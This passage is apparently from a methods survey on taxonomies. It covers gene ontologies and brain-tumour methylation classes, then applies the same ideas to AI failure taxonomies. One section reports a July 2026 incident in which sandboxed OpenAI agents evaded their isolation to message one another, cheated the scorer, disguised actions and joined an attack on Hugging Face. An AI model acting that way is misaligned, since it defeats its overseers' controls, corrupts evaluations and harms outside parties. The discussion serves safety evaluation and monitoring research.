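About two-thirds of NeXO's terms had no curated counterpart. These could be discoveries or accidents of the data, so Dutkowski and colleagues repeatedly removed 5% of the links and rebuilt the ontology to see which terms survived. They combined this test with a measure of how densely each term's genes are linked, and found particularly strong support for 449 of the unmatched terms.

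They then ran a new experiment on 73 genes from the part of NeXO that matches the Golgi apparatus, which sorts and ships proteins. They deleted each gene together with each of 741 others and measured how well the yeast grew. If two genes do related jobs, deleting either one should have similar effects across the 741 combinations. These were the average correlations, with a single pair in the last row:

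| Genes compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Random pairs | 0.02 |
| Pairs from the Golgi term as a whole | 0.20 |
| Pairs from one uncatalogued term within it | 0.27 |
| NNF2 and YEL043W, which NeXO had put in a small term of their own | 0.84 |

This is good evidence for the small term, because the measurements did not exist when the algorithm created it. The measurements are not completely independent, though, since one of the original networks came from the same kind of experiment.

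Another kind of data showed which genes yeast needs to grow under 418 conditions. 115 uncatalogued terms contained unusually many of the genes needed under a particular condition. One such term contains six poorly understood genes, and deleting any of them makes yeast more sensitive to mercury chloride. NeXO had at least one term with unusually many of the required genes for 244 of the conditions, more than any branch of the curated Gene Ontology. NeXO only equalled the best branch on data about which genes 183 regulatory proteins control.

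Dutkowski and colleagues also sent the curators a short list of terms and relations that already had support in the literature. The curators added "INO80 type complex", a parent term for two related complexes that rearrange DNA packaging, and a similar parent term for two others. They corrected three relations between existing terms and linked three genes to a complex that biologists had recently identified in yeast.

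These changes show that an algorithm can find gaps that curators have missed, but they are few compared with the 449 candidates. Two of the paper's authors investigated and curated the changes, so acceptance was not an independent assessment of NeXO.

Later studies tested ontologies made from networks in other ways. Li and Yip (2016), in *Integrating Information in Biological Ontologies and Molecular Networks to Infer Novel Terms*, trained a program on an old version of the Gene Ontology, and it recovered some terms found only in a newer version. This tests whether a program can predict what curators will add, but the curators may be wrong. *Identifying Candida albicans Gene Networks Involved in Pathogenicity* describes a NeXO for a fungus that infects people. The researchers used it to predict which genes contribute to disease and tested some of the predictions with infection assays, whose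 results don't depend on curators' judgment.

NeXO did not replace the Gene Ontology, and *A review on Gene Ontology evaluations* (2025) presents ontologies like NeXO as a complement to it. An ontology whose terms are mostly numbers would be a poor common vocabulary, however well it matched the data.

### Brain tumours sorted by DNA methylation

Pathologists have traditionally classified brain tumours by how their cells look under a microscope. The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes the standard list of types, and experts revise it every few years. A misdiagnosis can be serious, because surgery alone can often cure a pilocytic astrocytoma, while a glioblastoma responds poorly to any treatment. Pathologists often disagree about some types.

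DNA methylation offers another way to sort tumours. Cells attach small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to their DNA, and the pattern of tags affects which genes are active. A tumour's pattern reflects the cell it grew from and changes that came with the cancer.

Capper, Jones and colleagues (2018), in *DNA methylation-based classification of central nervous system tumours*, began with tumours that pathologists had already classified, at least eight of each type. They clustered the methylation patterns within each type and across types that look alike, then repeated the process and settled on 82 tumour classes:

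| Relation to the WHO list | Classes |
|---|---|
| Same as one WHO type | 29 |
| Part of one WHO type | 29 |
| Crosses the boundaries between WHO types | 11 |
| Combines WHO grades, which indicate how aggressive a tumour is | 8 |
| Not on the WHO list | 5 |

The classes are therefore data-derived, but the experts' types determined which tumours the researchers included and which ones they compared. Nine more classes cover healthy tissue and tissue in which inflammation or other reactions affect the pattern.

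To classify a new tumour, a program runs 10,000 decision trees, each of which votes for one of the 91 classes. The program then converts the votes into a probability for each class. If none reaches 0.9, it reports no match.

Capper and colleagues tested the program on 1,104 new tumours. Pathologists diagnosed each one by the usual methods, including standard molecular tests, without seeing the program's result:

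| Result | Tumours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Program and pathologists agreed | 838 | 76% |
| They disagreed, and the pathologists changed the diagnosis | 129 | 12% |
| They disagreed, and the pathologists kept the diagnosis | 10 | 1% |
| No match | 127 | 12% |

When the pathologists' diagnosis differed from the methylation class, they examined the tumour again and ran further tests, such as gene sequencing. The new evidence supported the methylation class in 129 of 139 cases. The WHO grade also changed in 92 of these, rising for 53 tumours and falling for 39.

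This comparison is much more persuasive than one based on agreement alone, because the presence of a mutation does not depend on which classification a pathologist prefers. But the pathologists presumably knew the program's answer when they looked again, and one of the further tests used data from the methylation analysis itself. They also re-examined only the disagreements, so they would have missed any mistakes they shared with the program.

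The sample contained more rare and difficult tumours than a hospital would normally see. Five other centres used the program on 401 tumours and also changed 12% of diagnoses, but the share ranged from 6% to 25% across centres. Knowing whether a changed diagnosis was better for the patient requires evidence about treatment and survival.

According to *Diffuse astrocytoma, AYA-type, frequently MAPK-altered* (2025), research on methylation classes led the WHO's experts to add new tumour types and subtypes to the 2021 edition of their list. The paper examines a further class using 47 tumours from 45 patients. These tumours tend to occur in adolescents and young adults, and many have changes in the same signalling pathway within the cell. The class was first identified by similarity in methylation, and its typical patient age and possible mechanism give experts better reasons to recognise it.

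### Which outside outcomes exist for AI failures

The tumour study could resolve disagreements between the two classifications because gene sequencing provided evidence that came from neither. NeXO's new terms were supported by measurements of yeast growth, which didn't depend on the algorithm's predictions. The comparison of brain domains was a weaker test because the categories were derived from articles and then tested on other articles. Psychiatric classifications can be tested against outcomes such as recovery and relapse, but relating one scheme's scores to these outcomes doesn't show whether it is more useful than another scheme.

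Evaluators of AI systems have some outcomes of this kind and lack others:

| Outcome | Availability for AI failures |
|---|---|
| A repair works | Available when someone can change the system and run it again |
| Success or failure on unseen tasks | Available when evaluators keep tasks back |
| The actual cause | Known for faults that someone planted, but usually not for others |
| Harm to people | Sometimes in incident reports, seldom in benchmark results or transcripts |
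| Long-term course, as with a disease | Little equivalent, because developers replace models every few months |

Repair is the most useful of these for diagnosis, and evaluators can test it more easily than doctors can. An evaluator can run the same model on the same problem many times, with and without a change, whereas a doctor can't undo a treatment and try another from the same starting point.

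A fair test of two taxonomies could follow the tumour study and examine the failures they classify differently. Suppose an expert list classifies the answer of 24 for Tracy's wire as an arithmetic error, while an induced list classifies it as a unit error. The evaluator can separately try giving the model a calculator and reminding it to convert units, repeating each test because the model may get the right answer by luck. If the reminder works and the calculator doesn't, the induced label was more useful. The evaluator should also test some failures on which the lists agree, because both may be wrong.

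Fixing a failure does not prove what caused it. Zhong and colleagues' remedy for misunderstood questions also reduced arithmetic errors, so a general improvement can make a specific label look right. To support a label, a remedy should therefore reduce failures with that label more than other failures. Gupta and colleagues partly controlled for general improvement by comparing targeted training of their simulated robot with the same amount of ordinary training.

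Prediction is a better test for taxonomies of capabilities. Zhou and colleagues' ratings predicted results on whole benchmarks left out of training, and a rival taxonomy could be tested the same way. The benchmarks need to come from different sources, or the test will have the same weakness as the test with articles about the brain. Good prediction also doesn't show why a model fails, just as an accurate forecast of relapse doesn't identify the cause of an illness.

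The largest gap is the lack of an independent measurement of cause, comparable to sequencing a tumour's genes. Researchers can study the computations inside some models, but MAST, AdaMAST, ErrorAtlas and FailureScope all rely on transcripts, answers or scores. Planting faults deliberately can partly substitute for such a measurement. In the hotel's payment system, an evaluator could delete the instruction to compare account numbers, collect the failed runs, and see which taxonomy leads raters to the missing instruction. The evaluator would know the cause for certain, although planted faults may be simpler than accidental ones.

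Harm is harder to study experimentally because transcripts rarely record it. To test whether a taxonomy separates serious failures from trivial ones, researchers would have to link transcripts to records of later losses, and companies have little reason to give outsiders access to either.

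## Failures that are new or rare, and categories that go out of date

Evaluators can plant a fault only if they have already thought of it. Some failures are too rare to appear in the data they collect, and others first occur when models become more capable. A taxonomy may have no category for either kind.

### How large a sample a rare failure needs

Suppose a failure makes up 1 in 10,000 cases, and an evaluator draws a random sample of 7,000, about the size of ErrorAtlas's. Each case has a 0.9999 chance of being something else, so the chance that the sample misses the failure altogether is

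$$0.9999^{7000} \approx 0.50$$

One example would be of little use to a clustering algorithm anyway. FailureScope needs at least ten tasks to form a cluster, and a sample has to be very large before it is likely to contain ten examples:

| Random sample | Chance of at least one example | Chance of at least ten |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.5% | Practically zero |
| 7,000 | 50% | About 4 in a billion |
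| 30,000 | 95% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | 54% |
| 160,000 | Almost 100% | 96% |

Screening takes less work than collecting 160,000 cases. If 1 in 100 of the transcripts a filter selects contain the failure, a sample of 500 of them has a 99% chance of including at least one example. But whoever designs the filter needs some idea of the failure in advance.

Experts can add a category without having any examples, so they may list harms that never happen. Data seldom justify deleting such a category, because an event that doesn't occur in $n$ independent cases could still have a true rate as high as about $3/n$, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. For example, *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* reports that in more than 2,500 runs, no agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Agents might still do this in up to 0.12% of runs, or about 1 in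 830. The real limit is probably higher, because the runs reuse 488 scenarios and so aren't independent. Likewise, a failure category with no examples in 2,500 runs may describe a failure that still happens, but rarely.

This arithmetic assumes that a failure's rate stays the same. If no current model is capable of a failure, no sample of current transcripts, however large, will contain it.

### The July 2026 incident as a test

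In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It had set up the agents to work in isolation, but some found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on the model-sharing website Hugging Face. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scorer worked.

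OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns behind the agents' behaviour: cheating on tasks, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation and adopting goals from other agents. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed were among those 198. Some agents read the messages and refused to take part.

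The incident shows why the timing of a sample can matter more than its size. OpenAI dates the first such message to May 2026, so transcripts from the year before presumably contain nothing like it. But such messages were common during the July test, for which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 40,000, the 1,200 would make up 3%, and a random sample of 7,000 transcripts would include about 210 of them. An algorithm could easily form a cluster from those, though they would all come from one event.

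Which failures appear also depends on the setting. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, agents were free to contact one another but often didn't unless the task named documents that another agent held. Those runs suggest a category for too little communication, unlike the July transcripts, which suggest one for agents that communicate when they shouldn't.

Three expert-curated taxonomies existed before the incident, and they differ in how well they cover it. One of them is MAST, whose current paper is Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. Another is a taxonomy of risks from interacting AI agents by Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. These are the closest entries in each:

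| Part of the incident | MAST | Hammond and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on the test | Disobeying the task specification | No specific entry; a single agent can do this |
| Persisting with impossible tasks | Not recognising when to stop | No specific entry; a single agent can do this |
| Unauthorised communication | None | Collusion |
| Adopting other agents' goals | Drifting off the task | Emergent agency |
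| Attacking another company | None | Multi-agent security, which includes "swarm attacks" |

MAST fits this case poorly. Its coordination failures, such as withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, are cases of too little cooperation. Cemri and colleagues define a multi-agent system as agents designed to interact, but OpenAI had designed these agents not to interact. "Drifting off the task", which *LumiMAS* (2025) defines as deviation from the intended goal, would cover both a harmless digression and an attack. Cemri and colleagues don't claim that MAST is exhaustive, and they built it from traces of programming and mathematics systems that used earlier models.

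A researcher who read only failed runs might also have missed part of the incident, because many agents had already cheated their way to an answer that, as far as METR could tell, the scorer would have accepted. METR also found that agents disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Any taxonomy derived from traces depends on the traces being accurate, so it can miss failures in which agents disguise their actions.

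Hammond and colleagues come much closer, and they published about 17 months before the incident. They divide failures by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate:

- Miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to cooperate.
- Conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate.
- Collusion, in which agents cooperate when they shouldn't.

They also list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. "Emergent agency" means that a group of harmless systems can develop goals or capabilities that its members lack. In July, METR found that agents working together reached milestones they could not have reached alone. The other six factors are private information, network effects, selection pressures, unstable dynamics, difficulty making credible commitments, and security.

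Hammond and colleagues' description of collusion doesn't fit the July incident perfectly, because they describe it as a problem of competitive settings such as markets, and the agents were not competitors. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), published two months before the incident, defines collusion as agents coordinating to get around safety constraints that apply to each of them, which describes the incident almost exactly.

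The third taxonomy, from the MIT AI Risk Repository, has a single subdomain for "multi-agent risks". The incident clearly belongs there, but the subdomain is so broad that it would also include two delivery robots blocking each other's way. A risk can also have a category and still get little attention. When the MIT AI Risk Repository team analyzed governance documents, they found that multi-agent risks were among the five subdomains that the fewest documents covered.

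These comparisons favour broad lists. Hammond and colleagues name more than 30 specific problems under their ten headings, and the risk factors can overlap, so some entry would probably fit almost any incident involving several agents. The right label is also easier to find after the event. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators described the attack as a surprise, despite presumably having thought about such risks before.

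Helping people recognise early signs of a failure is a harder test for a category. An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board in late May, but the company did not understand the implications at the time. Its report attributes this to weak procedures for passing on such warnings, and a better list of failures would not have fixed those procedures.

### When every model gets nearly everything right

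Capability categories can go out of date because models improve. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when models score so close to 100% that it no longer separates them. (This is different from saturation in grounded theory, where new cases stop producing new categories.)

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, became saturated in little more than a year. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

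Saturation is a serious problem for factor analysis, which relies on differences between models. Suppose two tests measure exactly the same ability, and each has $n$ questions. If the models' true success rates average $p$ and have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the correlation between their scores on the two tests will be roughly

$$r = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + p(1-p)/n}$$

The second term in the denominator is the variation from luck on individual questions. With 43 questions, an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the correlation is about 0.8. If the average rises to 97% and the standard deviation shrinks to 1 point, the correlation falls to about 0.13. A researcher could conclude that the tests measure unrelated abilities, although only the models have changed. If every model scores 100%, the scores don't vary, so the correlation is undefined.

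Factor analysis also misses abilities that no model has yet, so it can detect an ability only while some models have it and others don't. Experts can keep the category throughout, but they need harder tests to learn more from it.

Taxonomies are also hard to compare when an agent's success rate is already near its ceiling. In the Terminal-Bench tests, Cemri and colleagues highlight AdaMAST's lead over MAST on two agents and exclude the third, ForgeCode, as saturated. Neither taxonomy could have improved ForgeCode's results much because it already succeeded so often, but it was also the only agent for which MAST did slightly better in a like-for-like comparison.

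### Changing categories and keeping old counts usable

The two FrontierMath scores are also not directly comparable, because the 5% was on the original 50 problems and the 97.6% was on a corrected set of 43 that Epoch AI published in June 2026. Correcting the problems was sensible and can hardly explain most of the rise, but nobody can calculate the exact improvement without running the 2025 model on the new set. Changing a taxonomy likewise makes it hard to compare results from before and after the change.

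The MIT repository uses numbered versions, which the AI Risk Repository team lists with dates and approximate additions:

| Version | Documents added | Risks added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (August 2024) | 43 | 770 |
| 2 (December 2024) | 13 | 300 |
| 3 (April 2025) | 9 | 600 |
| 4 (December 2025) | 9 | 200 |

Numbered versions let people cite exactly what they used, which matters because both the categories and the entries change. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *December 2024 update* (2025) lists 23 subdomains, and the taxonomy had 24 a year later. Version 3 added about 67 risks per document, compared with 22 for version 4, so a category's share of the risks can rise only because the team added a few long lists.

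A second approach is to derive the categories again from time to time. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues recommend a new list for studying a particular system and a fixed one for comparisons over time, and they plan to update ErrorAtlas periodically. Between updates, evaluators can describe new errors and assign them to the existing 17 categories. This keeps the counts comparable, but it can force a new kind of failure into an old category.

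Continuous editing, which AdaMAST allows, keeps the list closest to the current system, but it is the worst of the three for comparisons over time because the codes can change between monthly counts.

Even a simple split can mislead. Suppose a team runs 1,000 tasks every quarter and counts "tool errors". In July it creates a separate category for malformed calls and keeps the old name for the rest:

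| | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool error | 60 | 63 | 26 | 27 |
| Malformed call | – | – | 40 | 42 |
| Both together | 60 | 63 | 66 | 69 |

The count for "tool error" alone fell by 59% in July, although the two categories together rose by 5%. Adding them makes the counts comparable with earlier ones only if the team changed nothing else. If it also moved some formatting errors into "malformed call", raters could measure the effect by applying the new rules to the failures from April to June. If they found 70 where the old rules had found 63, the new rules would raise the count by about 11%. The 69 failures in the last quarter would then correspond to about 62 under the old rules, so the apparent rise since spring would disappear.

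MAST has changed in ways that are harder to repair. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes the shares from an earlier version, and adding up the individual failure modes in the current paper gives different ones:

| Group | Earlier version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| System design (earlier "specification issues") | 41.8% | 44.2% |
| Coordination between agents | 36.9% | 32.4% |
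| Checking the result | 21.3% | 23.5% |

The earlier figures for coordination failures come from just over 200 traces, and the current, lower ones come from 1,642 traces that a language model labelled. We therefore can't conclude from the drop that agents now coordinate better. *Maat* (2026), which proposes safeguards against some of MAST's failure modes, omits their frequencies because they differ between revisions.

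Reference numbers can cause confusion too. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that settled on a midpoint between their forecasts, a failure that doesn't fit any single MAST entry cleanly. It names mode 2.4 as the closest match and calls it "state desynchronization", but in the MAST paper mode 2.4 is withholding information. A program that combined results from the two papers by mode number would mix two different failures.

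Merging categories is easier than splitting them, because anyone can add two old counts. METR merged attempts to trick the scorer with attempts to tamper with logs, which its classifier often confused. To split an old count, someone has to go back to the original cases, so evaluators should keep the transcripts as well as the totals.

OpenAI did this after the incident. It adjusted its monitoring to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in July, then applied it to records of an earlier training run. It found that serious cases of unauthorised communication, which nobody had been counting at the time, had become more frequent as the run went on. But OpenAI had tuned the monitoring with hindsight, and the company warns that future incidents may not resemble this one.
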